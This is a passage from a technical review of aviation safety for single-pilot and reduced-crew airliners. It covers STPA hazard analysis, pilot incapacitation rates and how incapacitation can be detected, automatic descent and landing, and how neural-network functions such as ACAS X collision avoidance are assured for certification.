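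The list of losses included delays and reduced safety margins as well as crashes. The same hazard can lead to very different losses. If the landing gear is not down and the pilots don't know it, the aircraft may crash on landing. If they notice in time, they abandon the approach and try again, which takes more fuel and time.

The control structure had one level for the flight itself and another for organisations such as the airline and its training department. On both levels, Alves and colleagues drew separate lines for the pilot and the automation even where they do the same thing, because they do it by different means. The pilot works a control by hand and learns about a new procedure in training, while the automation sends a message over a network and receives the procedure as data. Information that reaches the two by different routes can arrive in different versions or at different times.

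The table applies the four types to both controllers. The first entry for the automation comes from Alves and colleagues, and the others are illustrative examples in the same form.

| How the command is unsafe | Pilot | Automated crew member |
|---|---|---|
| Needed but not given | Does not lower the gear before touchdown | Does not command the gear down before touchdown |
| Given when it creates a hazard | Lowers the gear above the maximum speed for extending it | Commands the gear up while the aircraft is on the runway |
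| Too early, too late or out of order | Lowers the gear so late that it has not locked at touchdown | Commands the gear down too early with one engine out, so that the extra drag leaves the aircraft short of the runway |
| Stopped too soon or kept up too long | Moves the lever back up before the gear has locked | Stops sending the command before the gear has locked |

For their own entry, Alves and colleagues identified several layers of causes. The automation might have learned to lower the landing gear only when certain conditions are met, including particular sensor readings. The sensors might have failed, so the conditions never appear to be met. The underlying cause may be that nobody properly tested the sensors' reliability or trained the automation to work without them.

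The more revealing scenarios involve both columns. Suppose the pilot orders the gear down while the aircraft is slightly too fast. As required, the automation rejects the order and displays a message. The pilot, who is dealing with an electrical fault, misses the message and believes that the gear is on its way down. When the aircraft slows to a safe speed, the automation does not lower the gear because it has already dealt with the order. The gear is still up even though every component has met its specification. Airliners have a separate warning for an approach with the gear up, which would probably prevent a gear-up landing, but the safety of the arrangement then depends on that warning, and the analysis should record this dependence.

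This scenario leads to requirements that neither column would produce alone. The automation could keep a refused order open and offer it again once the speed is right, and it could treat the task as finished only when the gear has locked. Designers also have to decide where each controller gets its information. If the pilot's display and the automation rely on the same sensor, they will agree even when the sensor is wrong. Separate sensors can give conflicting readings, and someone then has to decide which to believe.

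Alves and colleagues state that analysts had previously applied STPA only to systems in which a human was the only intelligent controller and the automated controller was much simpler. A pilot who suspects a failed sensor may operate the landing gear manually, contrary to the automation's assessment, and the automation should query the pilot before opposing the action. If the pilot is incapacitated or means harm, the automation should override the pilot. Whether an action is safe then depends on what information the pilot and the automation each have and on the order of events. They found no guidance in STPA on representing either, and they propose combining it with simulation.

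They also suggest writing down what each party assumes about the other, so that engineers can check those assumptions against what the other party guarantees. *A Framework for Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, which describes work with NASA on urban air mobility, applies this kind of reasoning to a human operator and an autonomous co-pilot. Software checks a model of the team against stated safety properties, including under fault conditions. In the gear scenario, such a check would expose an assumption that the pilot always sees the refusal message, but it couldn't establish how often a busy pilot would miss it.

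### Limits of the method

STPA gives no probabilities, so an applicant who must show that a failure condition is extremely improbable still needs a fault tree, and analysts have to rank their findings by severity alone. This matters less for automation, because conventional certification has no failure rates for flawed requirements either. STPA can help find such flaws before the requirements are implemented.

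STPA's results depend heavily on who does the analysis. Alves and colleagues call it a largely manual process that relies on the analyst's skill, knowledge and judgement, and they doubt that it can find every hazard in a system nobody has yet operated. Thomas and Van Houdt (2024), in *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety*, a report for the FAA, recommend a team from several disciplines led by a facilitator with years of experience on large projects, and warn that success is limited without one. They are probably right, but their warning also makes it easy to blame a disappointing result on the team rather than the method.

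STPA also has no natural end. A fault tree stops at parts with known failure rates, whereas analysts can always trace a causal scenario back another step, from a failed sensor to inadequate testing to the contract with the supplier. The number of entries grows quickly too. Two controllers with 50 commands each give 400 combinations of command and type of unsafe control action before anyone considers context. Alves and colleagues want software to take over much of this work. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) offers a more formal structure for scenarios, both to help beginners who get stuck and to let reviewers look for gaps. Analysts can use such a structure to show that they considered every category, but they may still have missed some scenarios.

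Another problem is that a diagram showing "the automation" as one box hides the several computers inside it. Alves and colleagues reviewed aircraft incidents in which the designers had left out requirements for redundant computers to exchange their inputs and agree on the aircraft's state. They therefore propose repeating the analysis as the architecture develops and including the components' known failure modes.

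### What it finds that other methods miss

In an early comparison, an MIT team used STPA to repeat the analysis of an aircraft's wheel brakes given as a worked example in the 1996 edition of the SAE standard. The team reported hazards that the conventional process had omitted, particularly in software, human factors and operations. In *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, a mailing-list discussion of the results, Ladkin (2014) accepted that the industry needed something better than the traditional methods but was wary of generalising from one repeated example. An example written to teach a method is also likely to be less thorough than an analysis for a real aircraft.

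Thomas and Van Houdt report comparisons that are closer to practice. Rolls-Royce applied STPA to an engine control system for a large aircraft after the system had been through the standard assessment, independent review and two years of flight testing. It found a catastrophic common-cause failure scenario and 30 other causes of unsafe behaviour, which led to several late design changes. When other teams later analysed the same system, those using STPA consistently found the flaws that those using the standard methods had missed.

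Meanwhile, regulators had approved similar systems on other aircraft without STPA. On one of these, unsafe commands from the control system unexpectedly shut down both engines, though nobody died. According to Thomas and Van Houdt, this happened exactly as the earlier analysis had predicted, including the unanticipated pilot actions and the gaps in the pilots' procedures. A second double shutdown followed. Because the prediction came before the first shutdown, it is much better evidence for STPA than an analysis that explains an accident afterwards.

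According to a summary of a comparison at Beihang University in China, fault trees and failure modes analysis were ineffective against software and hardware behaviour that had led to 20 serious events. STPA identified the gaps, but it is unclear from the summary whether the analysts already knew about the events. On a car's forward collision-avoidance system, however, STPA and failure modes analysis gave similar results.

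In the FAA project, about 20 of the agency's specialists learned STPA alongside experts from EASA, NASA, Brazil's aviation authority and the International Civil Aviation Organization. They applied it to real systems that had already passed a standard assessment, and the organisers compared their findings with problems that had occurred in service but were unknown to the participants. The participants found real flaws that earlier teams had overlooked. All respondents considered STPA better at revealing assumptions about people and automation.

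Most respondents also believed the method would have caught the Boeing 737 MAX's problems more reliably than current practice, but they said so after two crashes had made those problems well known. The project did not take an aircraft through certification, and its conclusions rest largely on surveys of people who had just taken the training. Thomas co-wrote both the evaluation and the method's handbook, so an independent trial that also counted false alarms and hours of work would be stronger evidence.

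Analysts have less experience using STPA on the operations where it might help most. In 2013 another Beihang team applied it to a remotely piloted aircraft with an unusual shape. The team had little money and no good reliability data for the project, and it found STPA cheaper and more broadly applicable than the standard process. Thomas and Van Houdt also cite a 2021 evaluation of conflicts between large airliners and small uncrewed aircraft near airports. Neither study covers an airliner with a single pilot, and the landing-gear exercise covers only one of that pilot's tasks.

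### Using the two together

Participants in the FAA project thought that STPA could complement the standard methods on large airliners, and perhaps be used alone on smaller aircraft with lower risk. On an airliner, engineers can begin STPA before they decide which functions go to people and which to machines, while that decision is still easy to change. The constraints it produces become requirements for the software, displays and procedures. Engineers use the functional hazard assessment to grade the failure conditions, and fault trees to check whether random failures are rare enough. They can then use STPA to test the assumptions behind these analyses, for instance that two sensors fail independently or that a lone pilot will notice an alert.

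SAE International allows this, accepting in its guidelines that "other processes may be equally effective". But Thomas and Van Houdt report that, as of 2024, the FAA had no guidance for applicants who wanted to submit an STPA-based analysis, and its staff lacked specific criteria for reviewing one. A manufacturer that uses the method privately and finds a new hazard also has little incentive to disclose it, because disclosure may lengthen certification and invite scrutiny that a competitor avoids. Some participants intended to use STPA in their own design reviews, even where it was not officially part of the process, and to question applicants about unsafe behaviour that the applicants' analyses had not covered.

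## Incapacitation of the only person at the controls

Any hazard analysis of a reduced-crew flight must cover the possibility that a pilot stops responding. On a two-pilot airliner, the other pilot takes over. With one pilot at the controls, the aircraft's systems or someone else on board must notice the problem and keep the aircraft safe until another pilot arrives or the aircraft lands itself. How reliable this arrangement has to be depends on how often pilots become incapacitated, and published rates differ by a factor of more than 30,000.

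### Sudden, partial and subtle cases

The International Civil Aviation Organization defines incapacitation as any reduction in medical fitness that is likely to jeopardise flight safety, which covers both a fatal heart attack and a bad stomach upset. Sudden incapacitation, as in a stroke or an epileptic seizure, comes without warning symptoms and can leave the pilot unable to do anything. A partially incapacitated pilot can still do some of the job and may be able to tell someone they are unwell. Subtle incapacitation is a mild loss of alertness or judgement that the pilot may not notice, caused for instance by fatigue, lack of oxygen or a personal worry.

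*In-Flight Medical Incapacitation and Impairment of U.S. Airline Pilots* (DeJohn, Wolbrink and Larcher, 2004) describes an Airbus A300 captain who had a stroke during an approach. He flew too fast, did not ask for the landing gear, and only nodded when the first officer asked him about it. After landing, he twice applied take-off power on the taxiway, and the first officer shut down the engines.

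Between 1993 and 1998, DeJohn and colleagues counted 39 incapacitations among US airline pilots, in which the pilot could perform no duties, and 11 impairments, in which the pilot could perform some. None of the incapacitations led to an accident, but impairments led to two. In one, a captain's contact lenses made him think the aircraft was higher than it was. In the other, a cargo crew had gone too long without sleep. The likely reason for the difference is that a seizure is obvious to a colleague, whereas the impaired pilots probably did not realise how badly they were performing.

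### Conflicting rates

The 39 cases occurred in 85.7 million flight hours, a rate of 0.045 per 100,000 hours, or 0.45 per million. Evans and Radcliffe (2012) cite the figure in the same units, and an earlier study of Air France crews produced almost the same rate, though it also counted milder cases. In their report on single-pilot operations, however, Rutten and colleagues mistakenly cite DeJohn and colleagues for a rate of 0.45 per 10 million hours, which makes incapacitation look ten times rarer than it is. The same project's earlier *Report on pilot incapacitation management* (Rutten, Roelen and colleagues, 2024) gives the correct figure.

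The 85.7 million hours appear to be aircraft hours, since they average about 1.6 per flight. With at least two pilots in every cockpit, the rate for an individual pilot would be at most half of 0.45. However, some cases never reach the records. FAA researchers note that accident investigators seldom looked into these events unless a pilot had died.

*Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) gives a second figure for the probability of sudden and complete incapacitation, about one in a million per hour for pilots aged 55 to 65. This is the upper of two estimates in the 2024 report, which gives 0.06 and 1.04 per million hours for ages 55 to 64. The lower estimate is based on the general population's death rate from cardiovascular disease and the upper one on hospital admissions. Both were reduced because pilots are healthier than average. The true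 rate could therefore be well below one in a million per hour.

The highest figures come from a survey of European pilots in late 2023, with 6,300 usable responses. On average, respondents flew about 500 hours a year and noticed subtle incapacitation in a colleague about once a year, or roughly twice per 1,000 hours. The questionnaire did not define subtle incapacitation, and respondents mentioned fatigue more often than any other problem, so many of these colleagues were probably just very tired. Extreme answers, including one equivalent to 160 cases a year, also raised the average.

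Respondents had also taken over from a totally incapacitated colleague 0.05 times a year, or about once in 10,000 hours. This is over 200 times the rate that DeJohn and colleagues found. Under-reporting in the official records could explain part of the gap. Respondents may also have counted colleagues who had fallen asleep or had food poisoning. Nobody can tell which figure is more accurate until someone collects reports using a single definition.

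### The second pilot and the 1% rule

FAA guidance from 1993, as summarised by Rutten and colleagues, gives American figures for 1980 to 1989. On-demand flying, such as charters, had 32 cases of incapacitation and 32 deaths, all in single-pilot operations. Scheduled airlines had 51 cases, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft safely every time. The contrast may be exaggerated because the figures come from accident data, which may omit charter pilots who felt ill but landed safely. The pattern was the same in Australia, where the ATSB, the national transport accident investigator, found 98 cases between 1975 and early 2006. Most were in airline operations, but all ten fatal accidents happened on single-pilot flights.

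A second pilot does not guarantee a safe outcome. A review of 17 airline pilots who died on duty between 1961 and 1968 found that five of the cases ended in accidents, which killed 148 people. In one case that DeJohn and colleagues describe, a Boeing 737 first officer had a seizure during an approach, pushed the right rudder pedal to its limit and slumped over the controls. The aircraft was turning and down to 1,000 feet above the ground before flight attendants pulled him away and the captain could regain control.

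Aviation doctors take the second pilot into account when they decide who is fit to fly. Under the "1% rule", an airline pilot's risk of incapacitation should be no more than about 1% a year. Rutten and colleagues cite a 2004 paper by Mitchell and Evans for the rule. The usual derivation starts from a target of one fatal accident from all causes per 10 million flight hours. Medical incapacitation may account for 1% of these accidents, which is one per billion hours. The derivation then makes two allowances:

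- incapacitation is likely to cause an accident only near the ground, which accounts for about a tenth of flight time;
- even there, the other pilot fails to recover the aircraft in only about one case in a hundred.

Together, these allowances reduce the risk by a factor of 1,000, the figure that *Aeromedical Concerns About Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (Simons, Maher and colleagues, 2025) gives for the effect of a second pilot. An individual pilot's incapacitation rate can therefore be one per million hours, a thousand times the target. A year has 8,760 hours, so this is about 0.9% a year, which the rule rounds to 1%.

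Simulator exercises give some support for the one-in-a-hundred allowance. DeJohn and colleagues summarise about 1,300 exercises in which the pilot flying became subtly incapacitated at a critical moment. Observers judged that ten of them, or one in 130, would have ended in an accident. Eight of the ten were among the 500 exercises that also included a major system failure. The crews knew that an incapacitation was coming, so the accident rate in real flights is probably higher.

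Without a second pilot, the one-in-a-hundred allowance disappears, and so does the allowance for time near the ground, because an aircraft that loses its only pilot in cruise still has to land. Incapacitation of pilots at the 1% limit would cause one fatal accident per million hours, a thousand times the target, unless something else provided the same protection. In extended minimum-crew operations, the resting pilot can still provide much of that protection if the aircraft stays safe until that pilot is ready to fly. Simons and colleagues conclude that regulators need a new method of medical risk assessment before such flights begin. They add that under EASA's existing limitations, pilots over 60 and those medically restricted to flying with a co-pilot could not take part.

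Stricter medical checks are unlikely to offset the added risk of having only one pilot. Between 50% and 70% of in-flight incapacitations have causes that an examination cannot predict, such as gastroenteritis and blocked ears. Even for heart disease, DeJohn, Mills and colleagues found that known conditions did not reliably predict which pilots became incapacitated in flight.

### How often detection and takeover may fail

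Suppose that a lone pilot's incapacitation causes a catastrophe whenever detection or takeover fails. The rate of catastrophes is then the rate of incapacitation multiplied by the probability of that failure. With the incapacitation rate from DeJohn and colleagues, 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, keeping catastrophes below one per billion hours requires a failure probability below 10⁻⁹ ÷ (4.5 × 10⁻⁷), or about 1 in 450.

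| Rate used | Cases per million hours | Detection and takeover may fail at most |
|---|---|---|
| DeJohn and colleagues, as misquoted | 0.045 | 1 time in 45 |
| Ages 55 to 64, lower estimate | 0.06 | 1 time in 60 |
| DeJohn and colleagues, correct figure | 0.45 | 1 time in 450 |
| Ages 55 to 64, upper estimate | 1.04 | 1 time in 1,000 |
| Pilot survey, total incapacitation | about 100 | 1 time in 100,000 |
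| Pilot survey, subtle incapacitation | about 2,000 | 1 time in 2 million |

The misquoted rate would let a system fail ten times as often as the correct rate would. For sudden incapacitation, a limit between 1 in 450 and 1 in 1,000 is not demanding by the standards of aircraft equipment, but it would be hard to show that detection meets it. Even two-pilot crews have not been shown to meet it in service. Thirty-nine incapacitations without an accident are statistically consistent with a failure rate as high as 7%, and adding the 51 airline cases from the 1980s lowers that bound only to about 3%.

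This use of the one-in-a-billion limit is only illustrative. Regulators set the limit for individual failure conditions in an aircraft's systems, not for illness, although the 1% rule gives the same number by different reasoning. The calculation also assumes that every missed case is catastrophic. That is roughly right when a lone pilot with no back-up dies, but a pilot who is only drowsy may cause no harm unless they have to make a quick or difficult decision at that moment. The figure of 1 in 2 million is therefore not a sensible requirement for detecting subtle cases. Finally, the calculation treats detection and takeover as independent of the cause of the incapacitation, but a loss of cabin pressure could disable both the pilot at the controls and the resting pilot.

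### Matching a fellow pilot

In a simulator experiment published in 1971, pilots took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to notice a colleague's subtle incapacitation, and 90 seconds on average. Rutten and colleagues propose this average as the standard for a monitoring system. The standard is fairly low, since a quarter of the sessions in that experiment ended in a simulated crash, though the crews insisted they would have prevented this in a real aircraft. It is also suitable only for cruise. On final approach, an airliner typically descends at about 700 feet per minute and would lose about 1,000 feet in 90 seconds, so a single pilot's incapacitation near the ground would have to be detected almost instantly.

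One way to monitor a pilot is to record how often they use the controls. Boeing's Crew Alertness Monitor measures the time since the pilot last used certain switches and displays "PILOT RESPONSE" when it is too long. The monitor is inactive below 20,000 feet, during climbs and when the flaps are out. Airbus was developing a similar device in the early 2000s, but a trial on 28 flights showed that control activity alone was not enough to detect fatigue reliably. Inactivity is hard to interpret because a healthy pilot in cruise may have nothing to do for long periods. Software could also look for illogical inputs, but this would not detect a pilot who has stopped making inputs.

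A system can instead prompt the pilot to respond, like the vigilance devices on trains. If it prompts every two minutes and allows 30 seconds for a reply, it will detect incapacitation an average of 90 seconds after it begins. A 150-minute cruise segment would need 75 prompts, or fewer if the timer restarts whenever the pilot uses a control. Train drivers can learn to respond automatically without being fully alert. In the 2003 accident at Waterfall, Australia, the driver's foot pedal stayed pressed after he was incapacitated, so the safety device did not stop the train.

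Cabin crew could check on the pilot, as they already may when one of two pilots takes a short rest in their seat. If they checked every 15 minutes, sudden incapacitation would go unnoticed for seven and a half minutes on average. They could spot a sleeping pilot but might not notice subtle incapacitation, especially if they asked the same questions each time. Many cargo flights have no cabin crew.

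Eye tracking could work faster because cameras can measure blinking and eyelid closure continuously without touching the pilot. It is better suited to detecting drowsiness than medical incapacitation in general. Sunglasses, changing light, naturally drooping eyelids or a turned head can all spoil the measurement.

Physiological sensors measure the body more directly, but are harder to use in a cockpit. Chest electrodes measure heart rate most accurately, yet muscle movement disturbs the signal, even when the pilot is only talking. Wristbands are less intrusive but less accurate. Electrodes on the head can show whether someone is asleep, although electromagnetic fields interfere with them. Infrared measurement of oxygen in the brain is more robust, but it is slow and needs lengthy calibration.

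In a 2025 report, Rutten and colleagues found no single instrument that could detect every form of incapacitation. A fellow pilot can combine many signs, such as closed eyes, sweating, pale skin or an odd instruction, and can also ask whether something is wrong. A machine could combine several sensors, but the researchers conclude that current technology does not yet match a second pilot, especially in detecting partial or subtle incapacitation. Manufacturers plan to install monitoring systems but did not tell the researchers what those systems could detect.

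None of these methods would reliably identify a pilot who is healthy and alert but means harm. In 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner locked the captain out of the cockpit and deliberately flew into a mountain.

### False alarms and privacy

Detecting incapacitation faster usually means more false alarms. A sensitive monitor reacts to harmless movements and bad signals, while one that requires strong evidence may raise the alarm only after the pilot has been asleep or dead for several minutes.

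The rarity of real cases makes this worse. Suppose a monitor gives one false alarm in 10,000 hours, which most pilots would consider reliable. If real incapacitations occur at a rate of 0.45 per million hours, the monitor would still give about 220 false alarms for each one. On an airliner with a resting pilot, each false alarm would wake that pilot, who may be groggy for some time afterwards. On an aircraft with no other pilot, a false alarm might start an unnecessary diversion and landing. The system can ask the pilot to cancel the alarm before it acts, but waiting for a reply adds to the delay in a real emergency.

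Privacy law may rule out some of the sensors. Rutten and colleagues interpret the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and national confidentiality laws as allowing the use of individual medical data only for treatment or for approved research with consent, which might make it illegal to monitor a pilot's vital signs. This interpretation seems too strict, because the regulation also permits the use of such data for reasons of substantial public interest if legislation provides for it with suitable safeguards. EU or national lawmakers could therefore authorise monitoring, with limits on what the system records and who may see it.

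Pilots may be reluctant to accept sensors that monitor their health. Rutten and colleagues estimate that medical examinations miss at least half of pilots' mental health problems because pilots hide them for fear of losing their licences. Pilots would have the same reason to distrust a sensor that could reveal an irregular heartbeat to their employer or medical examiner. They might be more willing to accept a system that raises an alarm without storing the underlying data, but investigators and engineers would then have less evidence for working out why an alarm was false or late.

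### Emergency descent and automatic landing

After a monitor detects the incapacitation, the aircraft must remain safe without a pilot for at least several minutes. An autopilot can keep it safe in ordinary cruise. Dubois reports in *Incapacitated Lufthansa Pilot Alone In The Cockpit, Report Says* that a Lufthansa aircraft flew on autopilot for about 10 minutes after its pilot became incapacitated while alone in the cockpit. But the autopilot may disconnect after a fault, and some emergencies require action before a resting pilot could reach the cockpit.

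Loss of cabin pressure is the most urgent of these. At 35,000 feet, a person without oxygen can act usefully for only about 15 to 30 seconds after a rapid loss of pressure. A resting pilot would have to wake up, understand the alarm and put on a mask in that time. In 2005, both pilots of a Helios Airways Boeing 737 lost consciousness from lack of oxygen, and the aircraft flew on autopilot until it ran out of fuel and crashed.

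Airbus, Dassault and Garmin have built automatic emergency descent into some of their systems. The sequence is:

1. The system monitors cabin pressure and detects that it has fallen to a dangerous level.
2. If the pilot has not already begun a descent, the autopilot starts one.
3. The aircraft levels off at a safe altitude, typically between 10,000 and 14,000 feet.

An automatic descent could save a crew that has already passed out, but the aircraft also has to avoid terrain and other traffic. Airbus offers a function that automatically follows the instructions of the collision-avoidance system. Over the Himalayas, aircraft cannot safely descend to 10,000 feet, so Rutten and colleagues suggest either automatic terrain avoidance, which exists on fighters such as the F-16, or a ban on single-pilot cruise over high mountains. They also want the aircraft to handle an engine fire automatically.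 This would require great care, because shutting down the wrong engine could leave a twin-engined aircraft without power.

If nobody on board can take over, the aircraft also has to land itself. Airliners have been able to land automatically for decades, but the pilots choose the runway, set up the approach and lower the flaps and landing gear. An emergency system has to do all of this without them:

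1. It activates when it judges that the pilot is incapacitated, or when a passenger presses a button.
2. It selects an airport that the aircraft can reach, with a suitable runway and acceptable weather.
3. It plans a route that avoids terrain and flies it, while warning air traffic control.
4. It lowers the flaps and landing gear and slows the aircraft for the approach.
5. It lands, keeps the aircraft on the runway and brings it to a stop.

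Garmin's Autoland, the best-known system of this kind, can divert a single-pilot aircraft to the nearest airport and land it there. It is available for aircraft with Garmin's G1000 NXi or G3000 cockpit equipment. It can activate when the pilot stops interacting with the aircraft, although Rutten and colleagues could not establish exactly how it detects that the pilot is unable to fly.

Such a system is easier to justify on a small private aircraft than on an airliner. If the only pilot of a small aircraft collapses, the passengers will probably die without it, so a system that worked nine times out of ten would save many lives. On a single-pilot airliner, it would replace a co-pilot who can already take over. At the correct rate in the table, detection, diversion and landing together could fail only about once in 450 cases, so a system that worked nine times out of ten would be far too unreliable.

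Detection, the least developed part, may take up most of that allowance. The period just after take-off is also difficult because the aircraft is low and any delay could be fatal. For single-pilot airliners, Rutten and colleagues therefore envisage functions that can abandon or complete a take-off automatically.

Designers must also decide whether the pilot can switch the system off. In the 737 case, the first officer pushed on the rudder pedal during his seizure, so an automatic system might have to ignore inputs from the pilot's seat. But if it did so after a false alarm, it would lock out a healthy pilot. A cancel button would let a healthy pilot take back control, but a confused pilot, such as the A300 captain after his stroke, might press it too.

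## Assuring learned functions and the monitors that guard them

Learned functions, usually neural networks, will probably do some of the work that a smaller crew would hand to automation, such as spotting other traffic or reading signs beside a taxiway. A neural network is a mathematical function with thousands or millions of numbers, called weights, which a training program adjusts on examples until the outputs are close to those desired. The standard that has governed airborne software for decades provides no way to show that such a function is correct. Regulators are therefore developing a separate process, and designers often add a monitor that can take over when a learned function goes wrong.

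### Where DO-178C stops working

Under DO-178C, the current edition of the airborne software standard, development assurance links requirements to design, code and tests. Each piece of code must trace back to a requirement. Engineers also measure how much of the code the tests exercise. If some code never runs, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

Engineers learn almost nothing about a neural network from these measurements. One network in the collision-avoidance study described below has four inputs, five layers of 100 nodes and nine outputs, with about 42,000 adjustable numbers. The program that runs it multiplies the inputs by weights, adds up the results, replaces negative totals with zero and passes the totals to the next layer. The main decision in the code is whether a total is negative, so a few tests can exercise all of it, and they would do so even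 if the weights were random. Alves and colleagues similarly conclude that engineers can assure the hardware and software libraries to existing standards without learning whether the weights are right.

Pai (2025) points out in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that a neural network that stops learning before it enters service is deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input. It is still unpredictable because nobody can tell from its weights what it will do with a new input. Changing a few pixels can switch an image classifier's answer from "stop sign" to "birdcage", although the two pictures look identical to a person.

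Existing methods can still assure less critical functions. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have shown that some learned functions, including a classifier for runway signs, can meet conventional requirements up to assurance level C. The standard methods are not enough at levels B and A.

### Learning assurance, step by step

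EASA's alternative is learning assurance, which it describes in a concept paper on machine learning. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design on the way down and testing on the way up. EASA adds a second V for data and training, which makes the diagram a W.

The process starts with the operational design domain, the stated conditions within which the system is designed and shown to work. It gives a range for each parameter, such as altitude or visibility, and describes how the parameters constrain each other. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, argue that experts can often state the ranges but find some of the interactions, especially those involving weather, almost impossible to define in advance. They propose deriving the domain from recorded data. Each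 recorded condition contributes a score that is 1 at that condition and falls towards zero with distance from it. A new condition belongs to the domain if the combined scores there exceed a threshold. Experts still have to examine gaps in the data, because the data cannot show whether a gap marks a real limit or conditions that nobody has flown in yet.

The training and test data have to represent the whole domain, including rare conditions, and the labels have to be accurate. Engineers normally divide the data into one set for training, one for choosing between candidate networks, and one held back for the final test. They have to keep these sets separate, because if video frames from the same landing appear in both the training and test sets, a network can score well by memorizing that landing.

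During training, engineers choose the network's structure and learning method, run the training program and select the best result. Chance affects the result, so Christensen, Stefani and colleagues trained every candidate design five times. Engineers also tend to go back and forth between data and training, which fits poorly with a certification process built around completed stages and signed documents.

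The hardest step is verifying that the network generalises, meaning that it performs well on new inputs. EASA wants a numerical bound on the error, tests against the requirements, and evidence that small changes in the input don't cause large changes in the output. But it concedes that bounds from statistical theory are usually too loose to be useful for large networks. Mathematical proof is an alternative for small networks. A program called Reluplex proved ten properties of early collision-avoidance networks, but its computing time grows exponentially with network size. A later comparison of such tools found none that was both complete and able to handle large problems.

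Finally, engineers integrate the network into the aircraft. The version that runs on flight hardware may differ from the one they trained, for instance by storing its weights with fewer digits. Rounding differences can change the output when two answers are nearly tied, so EASA requires engineers to verify the network again in its final form. Conventional assurance still applies to the surrounding code and the processor.

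### Levels of application and the state of the rules

EASA sorts applications into three levels by the human's role. The reduced-crew examples in the last column are not EASA's.

| Level | EASA's description | Human's role | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Augmentation or assistance | Decides, with the system's help | System advises a lone pilot how to avoid traffic |
| 2 | Cooperation and collaboration | Oversees a system that takes decisions automatically | System shares flying and monitoring duties with the pilot |
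| 3 | Advanced automation | Remote or absent | System flies a pilotless aircraft while the data link is down |

The levels describe who decides, not how much harm an error could do. A collision-avoidance system that only advises the pilot belongs at Level 1, yet wrong advice could cause two aircraft to collide. AIN (2024) quotes EASA as expecting automatic decisions "under human oversight" at Level 2, but that oversight can be counted as a safeguard only if trials show that people can provide it.

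Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper, published in 2024, covers machine learning at Levels 1 and 2. In June 2026 EASA released a proposed Issue 03 for ten weeks of comment. It adds Level 3 and other techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward.

A concept paper is guidance, so EASA is also preparing formal rules. It published a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The notice responds to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act and contains general specifications for trustworthy AI. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that a second notice, planned for 2026, would apply these specifications to particular areas of aviation. In a 2026 paper for national authorities, EASA still presented both NPA 2025-07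 and Issue 03 as proposals. Some pilots want firmer limits. The European Cockpit Association considers "black box" systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or trace how they reach a decision, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. Taken literally, that would exclude most large neural networks, even if they performed well in tests.

The industry standard is also late. A joint committee of SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE is writing it as ARP6983 and ED-324. Pai described it as unpublished in 2025, and Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, who use the earlier number AS6983, called it forthcoming in 2026. In the United States, the FAA published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in July 2024. The roadmap sets out principles and planned work, and distinguishes systems that have finished learning from those that continue to learn in service,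 but it does not give applicants a complete method for showing that a learned function is safe. Until one of these efforts produces an accepted method, applicants have to agree on the evidence with the regulator case by case.

### Replacing the collision-avoidance tables

Collision avoidance is one of the best-studied uses of neural networks in aviation. Airliners carry TCAS II, which gives pilots instructions to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its intended successor, ACAS X, includes ACAS Xa for aircraft with pilots and ACAS Xu for uncrewed aircraft. ACAS Xu can also advise turns.

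The designers of ACAS X modelled each encounter between aircraft as a series of decisions with partly random outcomes. A computer calculated a score for every possible advisory in every modelled situation and stored the scores in tables. In flight, the system looks up the current situation and issues the advisory with the highest score.

The tables' raw scores take up hundreds of gigabytes. Even after engineers cut the horizontal table for ACAS Xu by a factor of about 180, it needed at least 4 gigabytes of memory, too much for a recent flight management computer, which has 512 megabytes. A neural network can reproduce most of a table in a few megabytes, but it gets some entries wrong.

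A safety net corrects those errors. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues built one for each of two simplified, publicly available systems, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents:

1. They trained networks to reproduce the advisory for every point in the tables.
2. They ran each network on all of those points and compared its answers with the tables.
3. They stored every point where the network was wrong, with the right advisory, in a correction table.
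4. In use, the system rounds the current situation to the nearest point and checks the correction table. If the point is there, it issues the stored advisory, and otherwise it uses the network.

The researchers trained and tested the network on the same data. This would normally invalidate the test, but it is legitimate here because the tables contain every input the system will accept after rounding, so the network never has to generalise. The researchers argue that the combined system satisfies EASA's requirement for a bound on the error because it makes no errors on those inputs. Even a badly trained network would pass, although it would need a bigger correction table.

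| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Points in the tables | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Points the networks get right, on average | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the correction table | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Plain table with one byte per point | 2.1 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

The vertical networks get about 810,000 points wrong, and the list of corrections takes up over 99% of the memory. The study's medians suggest that most vertical networks make far fewer errors than the horizontal ones, so a few of the nine probably account for most of the 810,000 errors.

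The last row, a simple calculation that does not appear in the study, undermines the claimed saving. The researchers compare their totals with the 4 gigabytes needed for the much larger ACAS Xu table. But their system rounds to the nearest point and needs only the winning advisory, not the scores. A plain table could store each advisory in one byte and would be smaller than the safety net for both simplified systems. The researchers estimate that a more compact format would reduce the vertical system to about 20 MiB. That would be smaller than the plain table, but not smaller than a table that packed two advisories into each byte.

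Networks could save more space at full scale, where the study estimates 130 million points for each vertical network and 1.2 billion for each horizontal one. With the same number of networks, the plain vertical tables would take about 1.2 gigabytes and the horizontal ones about 48. If the networks made errors at the same rate as before, the vertical corrections would take about 440 megabytes in the compact format, almost filling the computer's 512 megabytes. The horizontal corrections would take over 2 gigabytes and would not fit. The researchers warn that a production system would be considerably larger than theirs.

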